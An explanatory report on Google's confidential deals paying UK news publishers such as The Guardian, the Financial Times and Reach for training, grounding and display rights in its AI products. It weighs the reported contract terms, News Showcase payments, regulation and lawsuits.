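# Google's AI content deals with UK news publishers

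## What did Google and news publishers exchange before the AI deals?

Google has been signing confidential contracts that pay news publishers for wider rights to use their journalism in its artificial intelligence (AI) products. On 4 August 2026 Press Gazette, a trade publication that covers British journalism, reported that Google was offering such contracts to most major UK news publishers. Ponsford (2026), in *The prisoner’s dilemma*, asked whether publishers were putting short-term revenue and traffic ahead of the long-term health of their industry. The signings stretched over many months. Ponsford (2025), in *Google announces AI deals with publishers*, reported that Google announced the programme in December 2025 with The Guardian among its first partners. The Financial Times had signed by August 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*,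 reported that Reach, which owns the Daily Mirror, the Daily Express and many regional titles, announced its agreement only in October.

### Pages in return for visits

For most of its history Google paid nothing for the journalism in its search engine. It sent publishers readers instead.

The exchange started with Googlebot, Google's main crawler. A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and downloads the pages it finds. Google says it may crawl a news homepage every few minutes to catch breaking stories. A paywall blocks the crawler unless the publisher lets it through, and Google gives publishers instructions for doing this so that search users can find subscription articles. A newspaper that follows these instructions gives Google free access to text that its readers have to pay for.

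Google then indexes the site, analysing each page and storing the results in a very large database. When somebody types a query, the search software picks matching pages from that database, ranks them on hundreds of factors and shows a list of links. Each link usually carries a snippet, a line or two of text that helps the reader decide whether to click. According to Google's guide for site owners, the company does not accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. So neither Google nor the newspaper paid the other for an ordinary search result.

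Google made money by selling advertising around its search results. A publisher made money only once a reader had clicked through to its site, either by showing advertisements on the article page or by turning some visitors into subscribers. Visits that come through a link on another service are called referral traffic, and this traffic was what publishers got in return for their pages.

In a statement carried by Mediaweek (2020), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was sending news websites 24 billion visits a month worldwide. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, later asked publishers for their data. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) put Google Search and Google's Discover feed of suggested articles at 37% of online referrals, more than every other third-party source combined. That figure rests on 13 responses from unnamed publishers,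 so it is a rough guide rather than an industry average. It helps explain why the CMA thought publishers had no realistic option but to let Google crawl their sites.

This arrangement was never settled. *Why Google's $1 billion deal with news publishers isn't the end of their war* (Meyer, 2020) describes most of a decade of conflict over whether Google should pay to display snippets in Google News. Google argued that snippets bring publishers clicks. In a 2019 blog post calling for changes to the EU's copyright directive, it published research in which showing less detail about publishers' articles cut traffic to their sites by 45%. Google had an obvious interest in that result. The CMA now cites the same figure, though probably not for the purpose Google intended.

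### Answers without a click

Three Google products bear on the deals. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. AI Mode is a conversational form of search that answers in AI-written text with links. Gemini is the name of both Google's AI assistant, which people use outside search, and the family of models behind it. *Google's New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages* (Petrarca, 2026) explains that Google's AI search also runs on a customised version of the Gemini models. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* places AI Overviews and AI Mode inside search and the Gemini assistant outside it.

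Google says AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion users a month and AI Mode more than a billion, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026).

Any of the three can answer a reader's question on Google's own page. Someone who wants to know what time a march starts, or why a minister resigned, may read two sentences and stop there. Googlebot still copies the newspaper's article, but the reader may no longer need to visit the newspaper's site.

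Google's *AI features and your website* presents AI Overviews as a starting point for exploring links, and reports that people who click from a results page with an AI Overview are more likely to spend longer on the site they reach. Ponsford, by contrast, calls AI Overviews and AI Mode direct substitutes for the articles they draw on. Both could be right, since a publisher might get fewer visitors who each stay longer. But an advertising-funded site needs the longer stays to make up for the missing visits. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), a Columbia University study of platforms and publishers, described sharp falls in search referrals at many publishers. By June 2026, Google accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with publishers (Brooker, 2026, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*).

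Publishers could not easily stay in Google's search listings while refusing AI uses of their work, because the same crawl supplies both. According to the CMA, Google uses the content Googlebot collects for ordinary listings, AI features in search, AI services outside search and developing the underlying models. Two respondents to the CMA, the German rights company Corint Media and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, objected that publishers had consented to crawling only so that Google could display and link to their work.

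Google offered publishers a partial opt-out called Google-Extended, an instruction they could add to robots.txt, the file that sets what crawlers may do on a site. It withholds pages from Gemini's training and answers, but Rijo (2026) noted in *Explaining Google-Extended* that it did not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. To stay out of those, a publisher had to remove the snippets from its search listings or leave Google's index.

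Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI Overviews* reported that Google had considered letting publishers opt out of AI summaries without affecting their place in ordinary search, but decided against it. Google treated such an opt-out as a "hard red line" because AI summaries were "evolving into a space for monetisation". According to Press Gazette, opting out therefore meant becoming almost invisible in search. The CMA's evidence suggests a slightly less severe effect. A publisher without snippets keeps its links but would lose about 45% of its search traffic, according to Google research from 2019, before AI answers appeared on the page. Few newspapers could have withstood even that loss. The UK responded to this problem in June 2026 with a rule requiring Google to offer a proper opt-out.

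### One story, followed through the machine

Press Gazette reported that the new contracts cover both "training" and "grounding", which are very different uses of an article. For example, suppose a local newspaper reports on a Monday morning that the council will close the town's swimming pool in March.

Training means using text to set the internal values of an AI model. Google would add the article to a very large collection of other text. Software then has the model predict the next word in passage after passage, adjusting the values after each attempt to make the prediction slightly better. The swimming pool story has a small effect on those values, mixed with the effects of a vast number of other pages, and nobody can open the model and find the article there. The newspaper gets no links or readers from this process.

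Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content from search AI models already trained on it, according to the regulator's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The CMA accepts this in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* and does not require Google to try. A publisher that withholds its archive today therefore protects it only from future training.

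Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that adjusts a model for a particular use. Google might pair the swimming pool article with a good two-sentence summary, and use many such pairs to make the model better at condensing local news. The model mostly gains a skill this way. When the CMA consulted on its rule, Google argued that a control over fine-tuning had little to do with worries about lost traffic. This is a fair description of the mechanics, since a model that summarises well still has to get the facts about the pool from somewhere. But better summaries give readers less reason to click through to the article, and many publishers told the CMA that Google could rely on fine-tuning if they refused it other uses. The CMA agreed with the publishers and counts fine-tuning as training.

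Grounding happens when somebody asks a question. Suppose a resident asks AI Mode on Tuesday whether the pool is closing. The model's training ended months ago, so it contains nothing about the closure. The system generates a few related searches, perhaps one for the closing date and another for other pools nearby, and retrieves current pages from Google's search index, including the newspaper's. The model then writes an answer from those pages and links to them. Google's guide for website owners calls this process by its engineering name, retrieval-augmented generation, and calls the use of several related searches "query fan-out".

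The resident now knows about March and may or may not follow the link to the newspaper. Grounding uses the article while it is still news, when it would have attracted most of its readers, and the answer competes with the article page itself. Training uses the article once, and its contribution is diffuse and hard to measure or price.

A publisher might reasonably want to sell one of these uses and withhold the other. The Financial Times, the BBC and Guardian Media Group were among those that asked the CMA for separate controls over the two. Google objected to separate controls for its products outside search, arguing that publishers could free-ride by accepting grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training "which makes generative AI products possible". That argument has some force if everyone who benefits from AI answers should contribute to training. It is weaker against a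 publisher that never asked for AI answers and would happily go back to plain links.

### The money that came through News Showcase

Google had already begun to pay many of these publishers, but for something much narrower. In October 2020 Pichai pledged $1 billion over three years for partnerships with news publishers and launched Google News Showcase, which pays them for articles featured in Google News. The publisher's editors choose stories and arrange them in panels, with extras such as timelines, bullet points and related articles. According to Google's *New global publications sign on to News Showcase*, the panels carry the publisher's branding to show readers whose work it is.

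Showcase launched in Germany and Brazil, with other countries to follow (Meadows, 2020, *Google pledges $1bn to news publishers*). Nearly 200 publications in six countries, including the UK, had signed up by the launch, according to The Weekend Leader's *Pichai commits $1 billion to help publishers create quality news* (2020). Most major UK publishers eventually joined. Ponsford reports that national publishers and the bigger regional groups each received £1 million or more a year.

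Ponsford says Google got goodwill and some protection from regulation in return for the payments. He describes them as money for something publishers had previously given away, a place in "an obscure corner of Google News". Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, told him that Google was responding to the threat that Australia and the EU would force it to pay for news. Within weeks of the launch, *Google News Showcase* (2020), by the London media research firm Enders Analysis, had already called the programme an olive branch to publishers and regulators, and said Google was defusing a simmering conflict.

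Google says Showcase supports journalism and helps readers find it. Cox (2020), a Google product manager, wrote in the company blog post *Google News Showcase expands to help readers and publishers* that it contributes to the sustainability of Google's news partners. In August 2026 a Google spokesperson told Press Gazette that 2,800 publications in 33 countries were taking part and that the company was still renewing agreements.

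The strongest evidence for the goodwill view is Ponsford's report that Showcase paid best in Australia, where legislators pressed Google hardest. There is no obvious reason why the same panels would be worth more to Google there than elsewhere. However, Ponsford gives no country-by-country figures, and Kint speaks for publishers. Ponsford's phrase for the old payments, "money for nothing", also slightly overstates the case. Enders noted that Google was paying for editors to curate the panels and for readers to get past the paywall to some articles, both of which cost publishers something. It is unclear whether these were worth £1 million a year. Showcase was at best an indirect way to settle what Google owed for the rest of a newspaper's output, which Google continued to crawl without paying.

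Ponsford reports that Google's platforms drew 36 billion page views in the UK in April 2026, up 31% in a year and more than the next 24 biggest website publishers combined. According to Press Gazette's analysis, Google took £21.5 billion of UK advertising spending in 2025, up 7.5% from the year before. News and magazine brands took £1.1 billion, down about 5%.

That is a ratio of nearly twenty to one. In December 2025 Ponsford had put it at about ten to one, but he was comparing Google's online advertising with that of every professional online publisher, a different group. Neither ratio measures how much of Google's income depends on journalism, since much of it comes from people looking for things like car insurance. A publisher receiving £1 million a year from Showcase got about £1 for every £21,500 that Google took in UK advertising.

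## Who has signed, and what do the contracts say?

At least three UK publishers have signed: The Guardian, the Financial Times and Reach. The full list is probably longer, since Ponsford reports that many publishers are signing in private. Nobody has published a contract, so public information about the terms comes from a few sentences by Google, some guarded remarks by publishers' chief executives, and unnamed sources.

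### From twenty outlets to four hundred publications

Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) reported in July that Google wanted about 20 national news outlets for a first pilot. The figure came from one person at an outlet Google had approached. Google said it was experimenting with new kinds of partnership but would not discuss specific talks.

The launch followed on 10 December. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Google vice-presidents Stein and Zaidi (2025) named nine news partners, including Der Spiegel, El País and The Washington Post, and said there were others. The Guardian was the only British title named. They also described two experiments inside Google News. One adds AI-written overviews of articles to participating publications' pages, to give readers some context before they click. The other offers audio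 briefings. Google promised clear attribution and links in both. Unlike AI Overviews, which appear above ordinary search results, these article overviews appear on a publication's own page in Google News.

Google has since named the programme the News AI pilot. Press Gazette noted at the launch that Google was building on its existing commercial partnerships, most of which came under Showcase.

The Financial Times joined next, in a deal its chief executive, Jon Slade, announced at a London conference on 11 February 2026. *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes Slade as saying that the FT was licensing its journalism into "a series of AI pilot projects" and that "we don't yet know precisely where this will take us". Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, told the same conference to expect more deals, some "slightly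 more scaled" and others more focused. BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026), a Reuters story from October, lists the FT beside CNN and Axios as if all three were new, but Slade's speech shows that the FT had signed at least eight months earlier.

By early August a Google spokesperson was telling Ponsford that more than 200 publications worldwide had signed up.

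Reach announced its agreement on 13 October, in a statement reported by the trade magazine InPublishing. An AI system drafted a fuller account, which Abu-Fadel edited, so its wording deserves some caution. The agreement covers Reach's news content in the UK and Ireland. Piers North, Reach's chief executive, praised the company's live reporting, local knowledge and archives, and said he was pleased to work with companies "who recognise this value". Hayley Cochrane, Google's director of news partnerships for the UK and Northern Europe, said Google would "pay for enhanced content rights" and test AI features. Neither said how much Google would pay or how long the agreement would last, and neither listed the titles or products it covers. By Abu-Fadel's account, they did not mention AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini.

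Two days later, Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026) announced that the pilot had roughly doubled in ten weeks. Google counts publications, and a single contract with a group like Reach can cover many of them, so the growth could reflect many new contracts or only a few. Google has not said how many contracts cover the 400, or how many of the publications are British. The pilot is still much smaller than Showcase.

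It is less clear which other UK publishers have had an offer. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next told Ponsford that the offers are going to every Showcase partner in the country. If Kint is right, they reach well beyond the national press. Google's *The U.K.’s biggest and most local publishers join Showcase* announced Showcase agreements with the Daily Mail and General Trust, for titles including Mail Online and Metro, and with the Independent Community News Network, which represents small local publishers. These agreements don't show that any of them has signed the new contract. One "major publisher", which Ponsford does not name, told him in the summer that it planned to sign.

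Google also pays for journalism through other AI schemes, which reports sometimes conflate. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* describes a test that pays publishers according to how much their content contributes to AI answers. In September, Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google had been quietly expanding what appears to be the same scheme. This AI contribution pilot is separate from the News AI pilot, and Reach did not say whether it takes part. At the December launch, Google also mentioned arrangements with the Associated Press and three other organisations to supply real-time information to the Gemini app.

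### On the record and off it

The best-supported fact about the contracts is that Google pays. In February Tobitt could say only that the deals were "believed to involve cash payments", but in August Google's spokesperson told Ponsford that the pilot pays for enhanced content rights. Cochrane repeated this in October. Most of the other reported terms come from unnamed sources. In the table, a dash means that the statements these outlets quote do not cover the point.

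| Term | Google, on the record | A named publisher | Unnamed sources, via Ponsford unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Pays for "enhanced content rights" and delivery; no sums | Reach confirms payment but gives no sum, in Abu-Fadel's account | Single-figure millions a year each for The Guardian and the FT |
| Uses of content | Experimental AI features, with no mention of training in the launch post or the August statement | The FT is licensing journalism into "AI pilot projects", Slade says in Tobitt's report | Training, grounding and AI Mode |
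| Products | Article overviews and audio briefings in Google News, according to Stein and Zaidi | Reach names none | AI Mode |
| Length | – | – | Two years |
| Early exit | – | – | 90 days' notice |
| Confidentiality | – | – | Non-disclosure agreements |
| Lawsuits | – | – | No-sue clauses |
| Negotiation | "Different deals and different approaches", Connal says in Tobitt's report | "A long road", Slade says of the FT's deal | Take it or leave it |

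Ponsford reports several of these terms with the phrase "Press Gazette understands", which British journalists use for information they trust but cannot attribute. Readers therefore cannot tell how many sources a claim has, or whether any of them has read a contract.

Ponsford quotes an adviser to major publishers on AI strategy, a person with close knowledge of Google, the major publisher that planned to sign, and a second publisher that was glad Google was at least talking to it. The adviser and the person who knows Google are hostile to the deals, while the two publishers are fairly relaxed about them. This range of views makes it less likely that the whole picture comes from one aggrieved party, though each contract term may still come from a single person.

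Ponsford also asked Google how the deals work, how much money is involved and how publishers qualify, and the spokesperson gave a general answer. Google did not dispute the reported terms in that reply, but Ponsford does not say that he asked about each of them, so the lack of a denial is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

### Which rights Google gets

Google has broadened its description of what it pays for over the year. In December Stein and Zaidi wrote of paying for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software request data directly from another's, so Google could receive articles without sending a crawler. By August Google was using the phrase "enhanced content rights". In October, according to MediaPost's *Google Finds Links To Expand News Pilot Beyond 400 Publications* (2026), Google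 acknowledged paying for the delivery and use of content to develop new AI features.

Display means showing text to a reader. Using an article to develop a feature is broader. Google's wording could mean training a model on the article, or only something like writing an overview of it and testing whether people click on it.

Ponsford states as fact that the UK contracts include access to content for training, grounding and AI Mode. The Information reported something similar in June, but more tentatively. According to PYMNTS's summary of that story, *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026), Google was asking pilot members for broad rights that "could include" training, and the claim came from one unnamed source.

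The rights in a contract determine what Google could do with the local newspaper's story about the swimming pool closure. Display rights alone would let Google put an overview of the story on the newspaper's page in Google News. Grounding rights would let AI Mode use the story to answer a resident who asks about the closure. Training rights would also let Google use the story, and perhaps decades of earlier ones, to build its next model. A display-only deal is close to Showcase with a summary added, while a deal that includes all three rights covers almost everything Google's AI does with news.

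Ponsford's list includes two uses, training and grounding, and one product, AI Mode, but he does not say whether the contracts also name AI Overviews or the Gemini assistant. The Information reported that the pilot's article overviews appear in Gemini as well as Google News, which suggests that at least some rights extend outside search. It is also unclear whether the contracts count fine-tuning as training, as the CMA does. North's mention of Reach's archives is at most a hint of a training licence. Old articles make up a large body of text, which would suit training, but they can also ground answers to questions about the past.

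### Two years, or ninety days

Ponsford reports that the contracts run for two years. If Google gave every publisher the same term, and each contract began when it became public, The Guardian's would end around December 2027, the FT's around February 2028 and Reach's around October 2028. These dates are guesses, but publishers that signed months apart would probably also come up for renewal months apart, and Google would then negotiate with them one at a time.

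The source for the 90-day exit is the major publisher that planned to sign. This is perhaps the best sourced of the unattributed terms, because a company about to sign has good reason to check how it can leave. But the publisher was describing only its own offer, and nobody has reported that The Guardian, the FT or Reach has the same right.

If the exit is general, publishers could leave before the two years are up. A newspaper whose traffic collapsed in March could be out by the summer. Leaving would stop the supply of new articles, but it would not undo past training. The reports do not cover what happens to stored copies, or whether a promise not to sue outlasts the contract.

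They also do not say whether Google can leave at 90 days' notice, which may matter more to a publisher's budget than the publisher's own right to leave. If only the publisher can leave early, it could count on up to two years of income, but if Google can too, only about three months of income is guaranteed.

### Secrecy and lawsuits

Ponsford reports that the contracts include non-disclosure agreements, and the publishers' behaviour is consistent with that. Slade thanked Google for recognising "the things that matter to us in a licensing arrangement" but did not say what they were. Reach and Google announced a payment without disclosing its size. This is weak evidence, though, because companies often keep prices private without such agreements.

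Non-disclosure also makes the other terms harder to check. If Ponsford had the length wrong, or the no-sue clause was narrower than it sounds, a signatory might be unable to correct him without breaking its contract. Publishers still considering an offer also cannot easily find out whether a competitor got a better one.

The no-sue clause may be the most valuable thing a publisher gives up, but the public knows little about it. Ponsford's source, who has close knowledge of Google, said "no-sue deals" described the whole arrangement more accurately than Google's talk of display rights. The source thinks the deals have no product value and that Google is "renting peace". The source is plainly a critic, and these remarks combine a report of a contract term with an opinion about Google's motives.

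The effect of the clause depends largely on which claims it covers. A publisher might have a copyright claim over articles that Google copied years ago to train its early models, another over the use of today's articles in AI answers, and a competition claim that Google used its hold on search to get the content. A promise not to sue over uses the contract permits would be unremarkable, because a publisher can hardly license a use and then sue over it. A promise that also wiped out past claims would be worth far more to Google. One source's "renting" metaphor suggests that the promise ends when the payments do, but it is weak evidence of the contract's wording. Ponsford also raises the possibility that signatories give up their new UK right to opt out, which depends on unpublished wording too.

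### Take it or leave it

According to Ponsford, Google presents the contracts as take-it-or-leave-it offers. The headline of The Information's June report, *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing*, gives a similar impression. Slade's remarks seem inconsistent with this. He said the FT's deal had been "a long road", which would be an odd way to describe accepting a standard contract, and implied that Google had met some of the FT's own conditions.

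Both accounts may be accurate, but for different times. The FT signed in February, early in the pilot, when Google was, in Connal's words, testing different deals. Ponsford described offers made in the summer, after Google had begun to expand the programme. Google may have negotiated at length with a few famous titles and then sent everyone else a fixed contract, which would fit Connal's phrase "more scaled approach". If so, the terms Ponsford reports may apply more to the later contracts than to The Guardian's or the FT's, but no published evidence settles this.

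### Single-figure millions

The only reported sums are for The Guardian and the FT. Ponsford writes that each earns "single figure millions" a year from its deal. He gives no currency, but in a British trade publication that presumably means between £1 million and just under £10 million a year, or between £2 million and just under £20 million over two years.

The Guardian might be getting anywhere from roughly what Showcase paid national publishers to several times as much, in return for much wider rights. It is also unclear whether the AI money replaces the Showcase fee or comes on top of it. Kint thought the new deal "might be even a little bit more revenue" than the old one, which suggests a replacement with a modest rise, but he was describing a dilemma for publishers in general, not quoting a contract.

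Ponsford points out that both newspapers depend largely on revenue from readers and less on advertising and high traffic. Their fees are therefore a poor guide to what Google would offer a publisher of free, heavily visited sites, for which AI answers pose a different commercial problem. Reach has not said whether it gets a fixed annual fee, a payment linked to use, or a mixture of the two.

### Is Google ending Showcase?

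Reports conflict on what happens to publishers that refuse the new contract. According to PYMNTS, The Information reported on 25 June that Google plans to end Showcase. Publishers that refuse to join the pilot would "eventually" lose their annual fee. Ponsford likewise describes access for AI training as a condition of continuing financial support.

In August, Ponsford asked Google whether AI deals were replacing Showcase deals. A spokesperson said Google was expanding its partnerships through the pilot and continued to "renew Showcase agreements", but did not answer yes or no. The part of Google's June statement that PYMNTS quotes has the same line about expanding partnerships but does not mention Showcase, so Google may have added the assurance about renewals in August.

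The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Google can renew contracts this year and still plan to close Showcase later. A renewal could also be shorter or pay less than the contract it replaces, and Google has not promised to keep the programme open. But it has a practical reason to move slowly, since cutting off every Showcase publication outside the pilot at once would anger many newspapers while regulators were watching. Even if all 400 publications in the pilot came from Showcase, that would leave out about 2,400 of Showcase's 2,800.

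The spokesperson's statement is good evidence that Showcase was still running in August, but not a reliable guide to its future. The Information's claim is about the future, but PYMNTS attributes the report to an unnamed source. A real test would be what happens when a UK publisher that turned down the pilot reaches the end of its Showcase contract. Kint treats the threat as real. He told Ponsford that publishers have the Showcase fee in their annual plans and that losing it would probably mean newsroom layoffs.

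A dispute in Belgium shows that even the purpose of a payment can be contested. Cochez (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google*, that the media group Mediahuis had a secret deal with Google worth €40 million. Cochez, who writes for the investigative site Apache, had seen an internal policy document and reported that the money was compensation for copyright breaches by AI bots. Mediahuis replied that the money covered only the use of its journalism in Showcase. Six days later, in *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan* (2026), Cochez wrote that the document flatly contradicted this.

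Neither side has linked the €40 million to the News AI pilot, and a Belgian contract does not prove what British publishers have signed. But if Mediahuis is right, Showcase can still be worth a great deal to a publisher. If Cochez is right, a payment that a publisher publicly attributes to Showcase may also settle a grievance about AI. In that case, a British publisher that says it has only renewed Showcase may have agreed to other terms as well.

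## What is Google paying for?

Google already had most of this journalism for free, so its reasons for paying now are not obvious. Google says it is buying display rights, direct delivery of articles and the chance to test new features. A source with close knowledge of Google told Ponsford that the company is really paying to avoid lawsuits. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next thinks Google is bundling many rights into one contract so that journalism never gets a separate price.

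These explanations could all be partly true, because a single fee can cover several things. They differ most in what they imply will happen when the contracts expire.

### Display rights and a data feed

Stein and Zaidi's phrase about display rights and APIs describes Google's commercial partnerships in general, which are with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers in over 50 countries. Their launch post mentions the AI pilot only in the next paragraph. But Google described the pilot similarly in August, so the phrase is probably a fair statement of its position.

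The features exist. PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns* reports that Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, found AI overviews on Washington Post stories the day after the launch. An overview shows readers more of an article than a snippet does, so a publisher could reasonably want a fee for it. A direct feed also has some value to Google because it can supply text that a paywall hides from the crawler.

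The size of the fees is harder to explain this way. The Guardian and the Financial Times each reportedly earn millions a year, and Google has published no figures for how many people read the overviews or listen to the audio briefings. Google also seems keener on such features than publishers are. Bloomberg's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media Outlets* (2026) reports that Google demonstrated a tool for summarising news articles to outlets including The Washington Post and NPR at a meeting in New York in February, and that they responded coolly. Nobody has linked that tool to the pilot.

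Ponsford's source goes further and says the deals have no product value, which is probably too strong. According to US court documents summarised in RightsTech's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (2025), Google already saw grounding as a way to make money when it refused publishers a separate opt-out. It therefore has a commercial reason to secure grounding by contract, especially in the UK, where publishers have since gained the right to refuse.

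### Paying for access but not for training

On 13 January 2026, Roxanne Carter, one of Google's public policy managers, gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee a fuller account of what the company will pay for. Tobitt (2026), in *Google IP boss*, reports that the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, asked whether rightsholders should be paid when AI systems use their work. Carter replied that Google did not think it needed a licence to train models on material freely available on the open web. She argued that training finds statistical patterns in huge amounts of text, and that the model is not a database and Google does not build it to make copies.

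Carter added that "we are doing licences for access". She said Google might pay for access to material such as archives, specialised datasets and work whose owners have opted it out of AI training.

On this view, Google owes the local newspaper nothing for training on its story about the swimming pool if the story is on an open page. It might pay for the newspaper's 1974 report on the pool's opening if that report exists only in a private archive. The model would learn from both articles in the same way, but Google needs the newspaper's help to get the older one.

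Google has practical reasons to draw the line there. It can already collect open pages without paying. Training uses so many pages that paying one newspaper would invite the same demand from every other website. Carter objected to paying for "every single piece of content".

Google may have a legal reason too, though Carter did not give one. In the United States it relies on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts there consider whether the copying harms the market for the original work, which can include a market for licences. Routinely buying licences to train on open pages would help publishers show that such a market exists.

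Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that Google also distinguishes between two kinds of grounded answers. Google calls an answer "expressive" if it carries a publisher's brand, link or attribution, and accepts that copyright may apply to it. It calls all other grounded answers "non-expressive" and sees no reason to pay for them. A publishing executive told Digiday that leaving out the credit does not change the value Google takes from the journalism. This is a good objection, because if payment depended on the distinction, Google could pay less by crediting fewer sources.

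The distinction also doesn't settle the status of AI Overviews, the most important product. They usually carry links, which seems to make them expressive, but Digiday found Google unwilling to treat them as a use of journalism it should pay for. Danielle Coffey, who runs the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, told Digiday that Google's willingness to pay was "mostly immaterial" because the law should decide.

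In June Google set out its position again in a policy paper for an American audience, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. The paper says that the company is "exploring new types of partnership and value-exchange models", but the passage gives no rates or timetable. The headline on Brooker's article, that Google accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with publishers, was Press Gazette's wording and describes a stronger commitment than the paper makes.

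The paper compares training to an art student taking inspiration from a walk through a gallery. It says fair use in the US, and exceptions for text and data mining elsewhere, should continue to protect training on public web pages. It argues that copyright disputes should be decided on outputs, by whether a particular piece of text copies an existing work. Digiday described a different test. Under the paper's test, Google might owe the newspaper nothing for a well-paraphrased summary of the swimming pool story, even with a link attached.

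Google says it supports two kinds of arrangement. It is piloting partnerships with websites whose content makes grounded answers more current and accurate, and it pays for access to specialised material that is not public. It does not mention paying to train on open web pages.

Ponsford's report that the UK contracts include training is therefore puzzling. Carter's examples suggest an explanation. A publisher that has used Google-Extended has opted its work out of training, so Google can pay for permission to train on it and call the whole fee a payment for access. Google might also want written permission in case a court rejects its view of the law, especially in the UK, which has no general fair use defence.

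### Buying legal peace

Google faces considerable legal risk that the deals might help reduce. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, the month the pilot began. According to PYMNTS, the investigation concerns whether Google used publishers' content for AI features on its results page without properly paying them or letting them refuse. Google had been approaching news outlets about a pilot since at least July, so the timing is weaker evidence of a link than it seems.

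The investigation was still open at the end of October 2026. The Commission had sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, with answers due on 28 August. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the replies may determine whether the opt-out is enough. In August, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a French press trade association had asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews.

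Five French organisations then complained to the Commission itself and announced this in a statement dated 29 October. They represent magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites and other online businesses. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they are supplying evidence gathered since Google launched its AI search features in France in July. They have not published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the complaint is.

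Rijo puts the maximum fine at 10% of Google's global annual revenue. Press Gazette estimates that Google's UK advertising income alone was £21.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum is well over £2 billion. That is more than 200 times the highest annual fee reported for The Guardian or the FT. Even a small reduction in the chance of such a fine would be worth the cost of several contracts to Google.

But a no-sue clause binds only the publisher that signs it, so the Commission can still carry on. At most, Google might hope that its partners complain less. The Guardian and the FT have not gone quiet, though. Brooker's article of late June, months after both had signed, lists them as members of SPUR, the UK-based coalition that wants common standards for licensing journalism to AI companies.

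Google has been winning in court in the US. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued in 2025, as did the education company Chegg. They argued that Google used its hold on search to extract content for AI Overviews. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they accused Google of "reciprocal dealing", in this case making companies supply material for AI answers in return for a place in search. A Google spokesperson called the claims meritless and said AI Overviews create new opportunities for people to discover content.

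Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. His central point was that the companies had shown only an "expectation" that Google would send them traffic, "but an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). In his view, the old exchange of pages for visits, on which publishers had built their businesses, was just how a search engine works.

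In March the same judge, Mehta, had rejected a case brought by two smaller publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. They had accused Google of tying, or selling one product on condition that the customer also buys another. According to Press Gazette, Mehta thought the arrangement looked more like a sale on condition that the buyer supplies something in return. Penske's theory was closer to that description, but it also failed.

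The rulings leave some risk for Google. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that Penske and Chegg can appeal and that Mehta did not decide whether Google had broken copyright law. It adds that another US appeals court recently upheld Thomson Reuters' copyright win against Ross Intelligence, which had used its material to train a rival legal research product. Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), considered the problem better suited to Congress or regulators.

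Reach announced its deal two weeks after the 30 September ruling, and Google announced that the pilot had grown to 400 publications. This suggests that Google is buying more than protection from American antitrust suits, because otherwise it should have lost interest by then. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because Google had presumably negotiated many of those contracts before the ruling, and copyright claims and European regulators remain a threat.

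The number of publications is a bigger problem for this explanation. Kint told Ponsford that suing Google would mean "hundreds of millions of legal costs". Few of the 400 could afford that, so Google would gain little from most of their promises not to sue. The Helena case shows that small publishers do sometimes sue, but avoiding lawsuits explains a contract with the FT much better than one with a small local title.

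### Keeping journalism without a price

Kint's explanation depends less on lawsuits. He told Ponsford that Google wants to get what it needs "without putting a direct monetary value to the content licensing". He said that having to license content from everybody would materially reduce Google's profit margins.

Suppose Google paid a newspaper £500,000 a year for grounding and £300,000 for training. If those figures leaked, other publishers could use them in their own negotiations, and a court or regulator could use them to work out what Google owed. If Google instead paid a single sum of £3 million for display, delivery, grounding, training and a promise not to sue, nobody could say what the training was worth, and Google could maintain that it was worth nothing.

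The UK contracts reportedly combine many rights and keep the fees private through non-disclosure agreements. Payments that aren't itemised can lead to disputes like the one in Belgium over whether Google's €40 million was for Showcase or for past copying by AI bots. Carter told the Lords that Google needed "certainty as to what we are paying for", which a contract with a separate price for each use would provide.

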